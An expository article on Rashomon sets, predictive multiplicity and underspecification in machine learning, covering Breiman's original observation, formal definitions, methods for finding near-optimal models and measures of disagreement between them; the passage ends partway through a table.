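# Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity as evidence of underspecification

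## What are Rashomon sets, predictive multiplicity and underspecification?

A Rashomon set is the collection of models in a chosen class that fit a dataset almost as well as the best model in that class. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same input. Underspecification is a fault in a training procedure that lets it return many models that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently on other inputs. The terms come from neighbouring parts of statistics and machine learning, and writers sometimes use them interchangeably because all three start from the observation that several models often fit the same data about equally well.

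In the simplest case, a machine-learning model is a rule that takes an input, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, and returns a label, such as "will default" or "pneumonia". To train one, an engineer gathers examples with known labels, picks a class of candidate rules (such as decision trees up to a certain depth or neural networks of a certain shape) and runs an algorithm that searches the class for a rule with low error on the examples. A flexible enough rule could memorise the examples, so the engineer sets a random portion aside before training and scores the finished model on it. These held-out examples come from the same source as the rest, called the training distribution, so a good score is evidence that the model will do well on future inputs from that source. It is much weaker evidence that the model will do well on inputs from a different source, called a shifted distribution.

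The engineer usually deploys the highest-scoring model and ignores the others. But the others may score only a fraction of a percentage point lower and work quite differently inside.

### Breiman's warning

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses to a violent incident testify to the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. Breiman's statistical example is a search for the best linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman gave three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears twice among them. Each equation would therefore lead to a different conclusion about which variables matter.

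The effect also occurs in decision trees and neural networks. Breiman removed a random 2 or 3 per cent of a training set and got a decision tree quite different from the original, with almost the same test error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

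Breiman criticized statisticians' habit of assuming a form for the process behind the data, fitting it, checking the fit, and then drawing conclusions about nature from the coefficients. Two statisticians could do this with different forms and both pass the usual checks, which give only a yes or a no and have little power to reject a model when there are many variables. They would then have incompatible accounts of the same process. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that data modellers would be unable to determine which model generated the data. Breiman was warning against trusting the explanation that comes with any single good model.

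*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a more recent example of how much similarly accurate models can differ. It compares several kinds of model on a credit-scoring dataset with 23 variables. Logistic regression reached 73.1 per cent accuracy and an additive risk model 73.8 per cent. When the researchers scrambled the values of one variable, a measure of revolving debt, the logistic regression's loss rose by 23 per cent, while the additive model's loss did not change. An applicant who asked whether revolving debt counted against them would get opposite answers depending on which model the lender used, though the two are almost equally accurate. Rudin and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, since a large set of good models probably includes some that are simple enough to check by hand, or that satisfy a fairness requirement without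 losing accuracy.

Breiman's remedy was to judge models by how well they predict and to combine them when many compete. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, argues that which model's account is true matters even for prediction when a model has to do more than repeat its performance on the training distribution. D'Amour also doubts that averaging is a general cure, because the average of several contradictory causal accounts is rarely the correct one.

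### Defining the set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set formally. Let F be the class of candidate models, L(f) the average error of a model f on the training data, and f* the model in F with the lowest such error. For a tolerance ε of zero or more, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the best model errs on 10 per cent of the training examples and ε is 0.01, the set holds every model in F that errs on at most 11 per cent. The set therefore depends on the class, the data, the measure of error and the tolerance, and a change to any of them changes its membership. (Its share of the whole class is the Rashomon ratio.)

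Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) argue in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that a small gap in training error is a poor reason to exclude a model, because a model that does slightly worse on the training sample may well do better in use. They advise analysts to set the tolerance ε wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best after deployment.

### Conflict between good models

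The models in a large Rashomon set do not necessarily make conflicting predictions. The k neurons in a layer of a neural network have k! possible orderings (k × (k−1) × … × 1), all of which give the same outputs, so a huge number of weight settings may compute the same function. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks while varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the order of the training data, but those networks tended to disagree more.

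Predictive multiplicity occurs when two near-optimal models make different predictions for the same input. Marx and colleagues define it more narrowly, counting only conflicts on training examples, and their two measures, ambiguity and discrepancy, do the same. This suits their study of people already in a dataset of criminal defendants. But two models that label every training example correctly cannot conflict on any of those examples, however much they disagree on other inputs. The broader definition, which counts conflicts on any input, is therefore more useful for a system that will be used on new inputs.

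Multiplicity also differs from ordinary uncertainty in which models it considers. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), uncertainty covers every possible model, weighted by its plausibility given the data, while multiplicity covers only models good enough to deploy. When an outcome is close to a coin toss, the good models may all put its probability at about one half. Uncertainty is then high, but the models don't meaningfully disagree.

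### Underspecification as a fault of the procedure

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examine the whole pipeline, which consists of the data, the model class, the training algorithm and the held-out test used to validate the model. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models with similar error on the training distribution. This is harmful when those models behave differently on other distributions, because nothing in the pipeline favours the model its users would want.

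The simplest demonstration by D'Amour and colleagues uses a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so case counts from that period determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and the early curves coincide. At the peak, however, about 30 per cent of the population carries the disease in the first case and less than 5 per cent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same model, so the disagreement cannot come from a wrong choice of equations. Which pair of values the fitting algorithm finds depends on its starting value of D. Epidemiologists avoid the problem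 by using knowledge from outside the case counts, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

A Rashomon set is defined for a class of models and a dataset, a conflict for a particular input, and underspecification for a procedure. These don't always occur together. Several models may fit a dataset perfectly and conflict on some inputs, while a quirk of the training algorithm makes it return the same model every time. An engineer who retrains the model to check will then see no sign of the large Rashomon set or the conflicts.

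### An example with two cues

For example, suppose each object has a shape cue, which is 1 if the object is round and 0 otherwise, and a colour cue, which is 1 if the object is red and 0 otherwise. The true label is the shape cue. In training, however, every object is either round and red, with label 1, or neither round nor red, with label 0.

Two yes/no cues give four kinds of object, and each kind can receive either label, so there are sixteen possible rules. The training data fix the labels for two kinds and leave the other two open, so four of the sixteen rules fit the data perfectly.

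| Object | Training label | Shape rule | Colour rule | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not round, not red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round, not red | never seen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not round, red | never seen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four rules are the Rashomon set at tolerance ε = 0. If the two kinds of training object are equally common, every other rule gets at least half the examples wrong, so the set stays the same for any ε below 0.5. On each unseen kind of object, two rules give 1 and two give 0, so a majority vote among the four is a tie. This supports D'Amour's doubt about averaging.

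Held-out testing cannot distinguish the four rules, because the held-out objects are also either both round and red or neither, and every rule scores 100 per cent on them. A million more training objects from the same source would not help either. A label for a kind of object absent from training would. If a round object that is not red has label 1, the colour rule and the "both" rule are wrong. A second label, for a red object that is not round, is then needed to decide between the shape rule and the "either" rule. *Predictive Models Are Never Clean* (Recht, 2026) argues more generally that where everything rests on data, only new data can improve understanding, and that getting it quickly requires intervening and ruling out explanations by experiment.

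### Shortcuts

Colour in this example is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but fails under some shift. Many papers call it a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and used that, together with how common pneumonia was there, to make its predictions.

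Geirhos and colleagues built a similar toy task. They trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Any one of shape, location or the number of white pixels was enough to classify the images correctly. The network learned location, and its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. They add that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". This also applies to the two cues in the example above, where shape is the right answer because the example stipulates it, and nothing in the training objects indicates this.

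A spurious correlation is complete when the shortcut matches the true label on every training example. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, study tasks of this kind, some of which they made by pruning existing datasets. For example, they kept only the waterbirds on water and the landbirds on land from a collection of bird photographs. They observe that even a tolerance of zero then allows models that use the shortcut.

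The colour and shape rules fit the training data equally well only if colour and shape match in every example. If one training object in a hundred had a colour that did not match its shape, the colour rule would err on 1 per cent of the examples and the shape rule on none, and a large enough sample would reveal the difference. The colour rule would still belong to the Rashomon set at a tolerance of ε = 0.01, but not at ε = 0.005.

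### When the best model must use the shortcut

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best model for the training distribution must use a shortcut. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, and their judgement may have used information absent from the photograph. If so, a model that ignored the ink would predict less well on the training distribution. In deployment, the model is meant to help make the diagnosis before anyone has drawn the marks.

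The two-cue example becomes a structural failure if the instrument that records shape makes a mistake on one object in ten, while colour still matches the label every time. The colour rule then scores 100 per cent in training and the shape rule 90 per cent. For any tolerance below 0.1, the shape rule is no longer in the Rashomon set, so even a search of every near-optimal model would miss the correct one. In the original version, the correct rule is in the set, tied with three others. Whether the set contains the correct rule is the most important distinction for any plan to exploit disagreement among near-optimal models.

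D'Amour and colleagues suggest that engineers can distinguish structural failure from underspecification by retraining the model with a different random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the initial weights. If the failure is structural, models trained identically apart from the seed should show the same defect. If the model is underspecified, the defect can vary from run to run, and the group found such variation in systems for vision, language and medicine. I think this test is reliable in only one direction, because variation reveals underspecification, but uniform behaviour may mean only that the algorithm learns the same shortcut every time.

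### Which causes more data can remove

In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect into statistical, structural and procedural ones. More data of the same kind helps only with the statistical causes.

Small samples and noisy outcomes are statistical causes of multiplicity. A model's error on a sample differs from its true error by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d measures the flexibility of the model class. Quadrupling the data roughly halves this gap, so differences between models that looked equally good begin to show. With ε fixed, however, the Rashomon set does not shrink to a single model even with unlimited data, because every model whose true error is within ε of the best remains in it. More data does justify choosing a smaller ε.

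Structural causes lie in the problem itself. Several different models may share the lowest error, or the data may lack a variable needed to choose between them. Parikh's standard example is estimating the effect of a medical treatment when an unrecorded factor influenced both who received the treatment and who recovered. Without further assumptions, such data only limit the effect to a range. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range, but an experiment would.

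Procedural causes are choices model builders make about where the optimisation starts, when it stops and which kinds of model to permit. Better algorithms or a wider model class could in principle reduce this sort of multiplicity, though doing so is often impractical. The categories overlap, as Parikh acknowledges. Variation between random seeds appears under both the structural and the procedural heading. This is reasonable because the seed determines which model is selected, but it can only matter if several models are available.

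Parikh and D'Amour and colleagues use "structural" differently. The original two-cue example is structural in Parikh's sense because the four rules tie exactly at any sample size. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, it is an underspecified failure rather than a structural one, because a perfect model that ignores the shortcut exists but nothing in the pipeline favors it.

### Deference

If more data of the same kind cannot settle which of several equally good models to use, a system can withhold its own answer. This is called deference when the system asks a human or another expert instead, and usually abstention when there is nobody to ask. Marx and colleagues discuss a defendant who is predicted to reoffend by one model but not by an equally good one. They suggest that one may want to ignore the prediction for that person, or even give up on deploying the model.

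In the two-cue example, the case for deferring looks strong. A system that held all four rules could answer where they agree and defer on any object whose shape and colour do not match. It would make no mistakes on the objects it labelled, and it would not need to learn that shape was the right rule. A system that held only the colour rule would label a round blue object 0, with no sign that the label was wrong.

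With real systems, unlike in the toy example, nobody can list every near-optimal neural network, the handful that an engineer trains may all rely on colour, and under structural failure the correct rule may be missing from the set. Deferring also takes up human attention, and a system that defers on every mismatched object is of little use if most objects are mismatched. It remains an open question how much noticing that several explanations fit the data helps a real system decide when to hand a decision to a human, given that the same data cannot settle which explanation is right.

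## How many near-optimal models are there, and how are they found?

A system that defers when its models disagree needs models that differ in their predictions, so it matters how many near-optimal models exist and how many an engineer can find. When the models are small decision trees, a computer can now list nearly all the near-optimal ones. For neural networks, engineers can only collect some near-optimal models and hope the collection is varied enough.

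### Volume and ratio

Semenova and colleagues measure the size of a Rashomon set by its volume. They start from a prior ρ, which gives a weight to every model in the class F, and add up the weights of the near-optimal ones:

V(R(ε)) = ∫ 1[f in R(ε)] ρ(f) df

The bracket equals 1 when f is in the set and 0 when it is not. The Rashomon ratio is this volume divided by the volume of the whole class, V(R(ε)) / V(F). For a finite class in which every model has the same weight, it is the fraction of models that are near-optimal. The ratio is also the probability that a model drawn at random from the prior is near-optimal.

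In the two-cue example, 4 of the 16 possible rules fit the training data, so the ratio is 1/4. But this figure depends on choices that have nothing to do with the objects. If an engineer allows only the six rules that use at most one cue (shape, colour, the reverse of each, always 1 and always 0), only the shape and colour rules fit, and the ratio is 1/3. If the engineer keeps all 16 rules but spreads 90 per cent of the prior weight evenly over those six and the rest evenly over the other ten, the ratio is 32 per cent. The ratio also depends on the tolerance. With equal weights on all 16 rules, setting ε = 0.5 adds the eight rules that mislabel one of the two kinds of training object, and the ratio rises to 3/4.

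The example extends to objects with d yes/no cues that always match one another in training. There are 2^d kinds of object and 2^(2^d) possible rules. The training data contain only two kinds, the one with every cue and the one with none, so 2^(2^d − 2) rules fit perfectly.

| Cues | Kinds of object | Possible rules | Rules that fit | Ratio | Kinds on which fitting rules conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
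| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 64 | 1/4 | 6 of 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 16,384 | 1/4 | 14 of 16 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 1.1 billion | 1/4 | 30 of 32 |

The number of surviving rules grows rapidly, and they disagree on more and more kinds of object, but the ratio stays at 1/4 because each of the two training labels always rules out half of the remaining rules. The ratio depends on what fraction of the rules the training data exclude, so it does not measure how much the surviving rules disagree on other inputs.

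The ratio can also change without any prediction changing. If a linear model takes a person's age in both years and days, the weight can be split between the two in infinitely many ways that all give the same outputs. Semenova and colleagues therefore define a pattern Rashomon ratio, which counts distinct sets of predictions on the dataset instead of distinct models. This removes the duplicates, but it also merges models that agree on the dataset and differ on other inputs. The four rules in the two-cue example give every training object the same label, so they count as one pattern.

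### Estimating the ratio

For linear models, the volume has an exact formula. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus C times the sum of the squared weights. If X is the table of inputs, a step δ away from the best weights raises this loss by δᵀ(XᵀX + CI)δ. The Rashomon set holds every step for which the increase is at most ε. These steps fill an ellipsoid, and with p weights its volume is

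V = [π^(p/2) ε^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)] × ∏ 1/√(σᵢ² + C)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and each σᵢ measures how much the inputs vary in one direction. If two inputs always move together, as shape and colour do in the example, the inputs don't vary in the direction that trades one weight against the other. That σ is zero, and without the penalty C the ellipsoid is infinitely long. With 20 inputs, doubling the tolerance ε multiplies the volume by 2^10, or 1,024. The formula does not include the labels, which Semenova and colleagues note is unusual.

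For other classes they estimate the ratio by sampling. The simplest method, rejection sampling, draws models at random from the prior and records the share that are near-optimal. To get within t of the true ratio with confidence 1 − α, it needs at least ln(2/α) / (2t²) draws, or about 18,400 for an error of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. But that precision is useless if the ratio is far below one in a billion, because every draw will almost certainly miss. Importance sampling avoids this problem by drawing from a narrower distribution that favours good models and then weighting each draw to correct for the bias. For decision trees, Semenova and colleagues built random trees but gave each leaf the label that the training data supported.

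### The Rashomon curve

They used this method on 38 classification datasets, with trees of every depth from 1 to 7 and a tolerance of five percentage points, sampling 250,000 trees in each of five or ten splits of the data. For 14 regression datasets, they used the ridge formula with polynomials of degree 1 to 8. They then plotted the best training error in each class against the logarithm of the ratio or volume.

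As the trees deepen, the best error at first falls while the ratio stays about the same or grows. Then the error levels off and the ratio drops steeply. Plotting the ratio against the error gives a curve shaped like the Greek letter Γ, which they call the Rashomon curve. They found it on all 52 datasets, although some easy ones showed only the vertical stroke because even the shallowest trees had low error. After the error levels off, the set keeps growing because the deeper class also contains every good shallow tree, but the ratio falls because the class grows faster.

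Even the "large" ratios for depth-7 trees were only about 10^−37 or 10^−38 per cent, but a share that small can still contain more than 10^100 good trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth 4 on just 20 yes/no features, and each further level roughly squares the number.

Semenova and colleagues use the Rashomon ratio mainly as a sign that a simple, accurate model exists. When the ratio was large, five standard learning algorithms reached accuracies within about five percentage points of one another and did about as well on new data as on training data. The algorithms sometimes also had similar accuracies when the ratio was small. One explanation they offer is that highly correlated inputs shrink the ratio artificially. This makes the ratio a poor warning sign for shortcuts, because a shortcut is always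 correlated with the right cue in training.

### Noise enlarges the set

Noisy labels can also enlarge a Rashomon set. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped each label in 12 datasets with a probability of up to 25 per cent. They made 25 noisy copies of each dataset at each noise level and counted the near-optimal sparse trees of depth 4 for every copy. On average, the number of trees rose with the noise, and so did the Rashomon ratio, since the class of trees had not changed. The trees' predictions also grew more varied on all but two of the datasets, which were probably noisy to begin with.

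Label noise should enlarge the Rashomon set because it shrinks the differences in error between models. If each label flips with probability q, a model with error e on clean labels has error q + (1 − 2q)e on noisy ones. The gap between any two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2q, which is one half when q is 0.25. A model that trails the best by two percentage points on clean labels then trails it by one point on noisy labels, which puts it in a set with ε = 0.01.

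The group also describes an indirect effect of noise, through the analyst's choice of model class. Noise widens the gap between training and validation error, and a careful analyst responds by choosing a simpler class of models. On 19 datasets, the group found that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. They acknowledge that their support for the link between noise and larger sets is mostly experimental, since they have no lower bound on how varied the predictions must become.

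The result is a reason not to treat a large set as a sign that the right rule is in doubt when deciding whether to defer to a human. Flipping a quarter of the labels in the two-cue example narrows the gap between the four fitting rules and the next best from 0.5 to 0.25, but it doesn't change how much shape and colour conflict. Noise can also fill a set with models that disagree on cases where the label is nearly random, and a human may do no better than the models on those cases.

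### Listing every good tree

Finding the members of a Rashomon set is harder than estimating its size. Finding even one best decision tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Two programs, TreeFARMS and SORTeD, can still list every near-optimal sparse tree when the problem is small enough.

They can do this without building each tree because a split divides the data into two parts that the program can solve separately. A tree's score is its number of errors plus a fixed penalty for each leaf, and the tolerance sets an upper limit on that score. If the lowest possible scores for the two parts add up to more than the limit, every tree that begins with that split exceeds it too, and the program drops them all at once. It also stores the results for each part, since many trees share them. Even so, time and memory grow exponentially with depth and the number of features.

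PRAXIS, the approximation by Heile and colleagues, saves time by using a fast heuristic to find a good tree for each part of the data instead of the best one. Suppose the budget, the highest objective value allowed for a whole tree, is 103. If the heuristic's trees for the two sides of a split have objective values of 60 and 45, PRAXIS discards the split because they total 105. If the values are 60 and 41, it keeps the split and searches the left side for trees with values up to 103 − 41 = 62. If the search on the right then finds a tree with a value of 39, PRAXIS raises the left budget to 103 − 39 = 64 and searches the left side again.

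Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the budget, but PRAXIS can miss other trees that are too. In the discarded split above, the best trees might have had costs of 58 and 44, a total of 102, and PRAXIS would then miss every tree built on them. Heile and colleagues measured how often this happens on 22 datasets for which they had the exact set, using trees of depth 5 and a tolerance of 3 per cent of the best tree's cost. PRAXIS often recovered the whole set, and its average recovery was above 98 per cent on every dataset.

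PRAXIS is also far faster than the exact programs. On a dataset of 5,000 customers with 472 yes/no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTeD took nearly 35 hours, while TreeFARMS exceeded the limit of 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. On a physics dataset with 11 million examples, PRAXIS took 40 minutes and no competing program finished. The recovery figures come only from problems that an exact program could solve, so how much PRAXIS misses on the hardest ones is unknown.

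Heile and colleagues also tried the simple alternative of resampling the data many times and fitting one tree to each sample, with the same time limit as PRAXIS. On the four large datasets they show, it found either none of the estimated Rashomon set or a small fraction of it. This is a bad sign for neural networks, where repeated training is the standard method and nobody has a complete list of near-optimal models to check it against.

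Exact or approximate methods exist for a few other simple classes, such as sparse additive models and scoring systems that add up a few points. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) extends the approach to a type of image classifier that compares parts of a picture with learned examples. Each of these methods searches a single class, although engineers usually try several. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, search across model classes and their settings together. Their algorithm, TruVaRImp, has to find the region of near-optimal settings without knowing its boundary, which depends on the still-unknown best model. It matched or beat the alternatives they tried, including plain sampling. They also found that feature importance varied between classes, and they question the habit of interpreting data through just one.

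### How much room a trained network takes up

Nobody can list every near-optimal setting of a neural network's weights, but researchers can estimate how much of the space of weights such settings fill. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) examines Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. It estimates the chance that a model with weights drawn at random, from the distribution used to set them before training, would behave almost exactly like the trained model. The two models had to differ by at most 0.01 nats of KL divergence on average, a measure of the gap between two sets of predicted probabilities. The estimated chance was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

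Scherlis and Belrose get this figure by starting at the trained weights, moving in random directions until the behaviour changes by more than the cutoff, and computing a volume from the distances. A few very long directions account for most of that volume, and random directions almost always miss them, so the plain estimate is very likely millions of orders of magnitude too small. Favouring the flatter directions raises the estimate, but they do not know how close it now is to the truth.

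The result covers only one neighbourhood of networks that behave alike, so it is not a Rashomon ratio. A Rashomon set also includes every other network with low error, however differently it treats new inputs. The number's extreme size comes mostly from the number of weights, each of which contributes about 12 zeros. The volume grew in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights. The ridge formula depends on tolerance in the same way. For Pythia 31M, loosening the cutoff tenfold multiplies the volume by about 10^15,000,000.

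According to the volume hypothesis, training tends to return the kinds of low-error network that fill the most weight space. In partial support, Scherlis and Belrose found that an image classifier trained to fit its training data but do badly on other images took up less space than an ordinary one. They think the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which training picks networks exactly in proportion to their fit and their volume, is probably false for real networks. If a weaker form is true, a count of rules is a poor guide to which ones an engineer will get by retraining. In the two-cue example, the shape rule and the colour rule are each one of four, but one of them could fill nearly all of a network's weight space.

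### Sampling near-optimal networks

The standard way to sample near-optimal networks is to train again with a new random seed. Each run can end up anywhere in the space of weights, but takes as much compute as the original, and some runs finish outside the tolerance. Methods that use less compute make variants of a single trained network.

One of these is dropout sampling. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, usually during training to prevent overfitting. Leaving it on afterwards at a low rate gives a slightly different network for each random choice of neurons, and most of these should still be accurate. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) drew 5,000 networks at each of ten dropout rates from 1 to 10 per cent, giving 50,000 variants for each dataset without any retraining. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice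 for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the method as a baseline for networks that predict through human-labelled concepts.

The choice of rate has a large effect on the result. On a census income prediction task, Baltz and colleagues found that the share of people for whom at least one variant contradicted the original network ranged from 20 to 74 per cent, even at rates of 3 per cent or less. Part of this range arises because they built the original network in two ways, but the figure still depends on the sampler's settings as well as the task.

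Unlike dropout, adversarial weight perturbation aims for disagreement. It adjusts the weights of a trained network to push its prediction for one input towards another label while keeping the network accurate. But it needs a separate search for every pair of input and label, and Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026), in *DIVERSE*, consider it impractical for large networks.

Their own method searches for many disagreements at once. They freeze a trained network and insert small layers that rescale and shift the signal h entering each neuron:

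h → γh + β, with γ = 1 + tanh(zW₁) and β = tanh(zW₂)

W₁ and W₂ are fixed random matrices, so the short list of numbers z controls the whole network. Setting z to zero gives back the original network, and the tanh function keeps γ between 0 and 2 and β between −1 and 1. The search method, CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidates for z from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, moves the distribution towards the better ones and repeats.

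The score is the candidate's disagreement with the original network multiplied by exp(−Δ²/(2ε²)), where Δ is the relative increase in training loss. A loss increase of ε reduces the score to 61 per cent of the disagreement, and an increase of 2ε reduces it to 14 per cent. After the search, Eerlings and colleagues keep only the candidates within ε of the original on separate validation data, then measure their diversity on a test set.

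They tried the method on handwritten digits (MNIST, with a three-layer network that was 98 per cent accurate), small chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). On each dataset, it found several accurate networks that made different predictions. These networks were about as diverse as retrained ones but took less computation to produce, and they were usually more diverse than dropout samples.

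This search may not expose a shortcut, because its score rewards disagreement only on the training inputs. In the two-cue example, all four fitting rules agree on every training object, so switching from colour to shape would not raise a network's score. The search could still find such a network, but the score does not steer it towards one. Methods that train networks to disagree on unlabelled inputs from a shifted distribution avoid this particular problem.

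Eerlings and colleagues also report a "Rashomon ratio", the share of candidates from their search that met the tolerance. This is the search's success rate, so a better search would raise it even if the problem stayed the same. It cannot be compared with the ratios for decision trees, where the denominator is the whole model class.

### What a sample leaves out

Methods that sample networks find only a small part of the Rashomon set, but the sample can still give a lower bound on some measures. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one near-optimal model contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that changes when one other near-optimal model replaces the baseline. Neither can fall as more models are added, so a sample gives a lower bound on both, provided that every sampled model is within the tolerance. Average disagreement in a sample is not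 a lower bound, because a search designed to find disagreement may find models that disagree more, on average, than the full set does.

The gap can be large when training favours one solution. Suppose that 99 training runs in 100 return the colour rule and the other returns the shape rule. Ten runs will then all return the colour rule about 90 per cent of the time, and an engineer needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the shape rule at least once. Finding more than one rule is not always enough either. The colour rule and the "both" rule differ on red objects that are not round, but both mislabel a round blue one, so a system that held only these two would give the wrong answer with no sign of trouble.

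Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, show that when models decide who gets a scarce resource, they can miss many equally good allocations. In their illustration, ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places. There are 60 ways to choose four qualified people and one unqualified person, all equally good by the number of qualified people chosen, but two equally good models lead to only two of them. In a healthcare case study, the allocations from sampled models were unrepresentative of all the equally good ones. Sampling is only part of the explanation. Jain and colleagues also blame the practice of always picking the people with the best scores, and biases in the data that every near-optimal model shares. A complete list of the Rashomon set would not fix either of these problems.

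Li, Barnard and Deng argue in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* that a sampler should return a small subset of near-optimal models whose explanations differ, rather than the full set. That suits a person who wants to compare explanations. A system that answers only when the models agree needs a more complete set, because even one missing model might have disagreed.

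### Choosing the tolerance

Researchers set ε in different ways, so the resulting sets are hard to compare. Semenova and colleagues allow five percentage points of extra error, while Heile and colleagues allow an objective value up to 3 per cent above the best tree's. If the best model errs on 2 per cent of examples, a five-point margin admits models with up to 7 per cent error, while a 3 per cent margin applied to error alone stops at 2.06 per cent. If the best model errs on 30 per cent, the limits are 35 and 30.9 per cent. Heile and colleagues' objective also includes a penalty for each leaf. In their main timing tests, each leaf adds as much to the objective as errors on 2 per cent of the examples, so a smaller tree can enter the set with noticeably more errors.

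Flexible networks can memorise their training examples, so a tolerance on training error would admit some networks that are useless on new data. This is a good reason to apply the tolerance to validation data, as Eerlings and colleagues do.

The amount of data gives a rough minimum for ε. Semenova and colleagues prove that, for a model fixed in advance, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on n examples by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). With 1,000 examples and t = 0.04, this limit is about 4 per cent. With 100,000 examples, t = 0.004 gives the same limit. The bound is cautious, but it helps quantify Marx and colleagues' case for a wide tolerance. With 1,000 examples, an ε of 0.1 percentage points may well be too tight. Semenova and colleagues found that the Rashomon curve kept its shape when they changed ε, though the Rashomon ratio fell as they reduced it.

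Too wide a tolerance is also harmful for a system that defers. Under the consensus rule, a system answers only when every model in its set agrees. At ε = 0.5 in the two-cue example, the set includes rules that mislabel round red objects and rules that mislabel objects with neither cue. This leaves no kind of object on which all the rules agree, so the system defers on everything.

Between these extremes, a wider tolerance can help even when the set lacks the correct rule. In the faulty-instrument version of the example, the shape rule is outside the set at any tolerance below 0.1. If the mistakes fall evenly on the two kinds of object, the "both" and "either" rules each err on 5 per cent of objects. At ε = 0.01 the set contains only the colour rule, so the system never defers. At ε = 0.05 the set still lacks the shape rule but now includes the "both" and "either" rules. These contradict each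 other on every object whose recorded cues do not match, so the system defers on all of those objects. They include one in ten training-like objects, all of which the colour rule would have labelled correctly. To know that this trade is worthwhile, the engineer has to know that the instrument makes mistakes, which cannot be learned from the training error.

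## How is disagreement between near-optimal models measured?

Under the consensus rule, the number of cases a system sends to a human depends on how often its near-optimal models disagree, so engineers need a way to measure disagreement. Some measures record whether any near-optimal model contradicts the rest on an input, and others record how many do. The same set of models can conflict on every input by one measure and on almost none by another.

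### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues take the model with the lowest training error, f*, as the baseline and compare it with every model f in the Rashomon set R(ε). On n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, their two measures are

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over f in R(ε) of 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f*(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over f in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f*(xᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the two models disagree on an input and 0 when they agree. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. To compute ambiguity, one looks for a model that disagrees separately for each person. Discrepancy uses a single competing model for everyone, so it can never exceed ambiguity.

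Ambiguity is also the share of inputs on which a system that applied the consensus rule to the whole Rashomon set would defer, so the system's coverage would be 1 minus the ambiguity. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) also interpret ambiguity as an abstention rate in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*.

Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 points that have two binary features. The label is positive when exactly one feature is 1. No linear rule can get all four combinations right, and the four best rules each get one wrong.

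| Features | Points | Label | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
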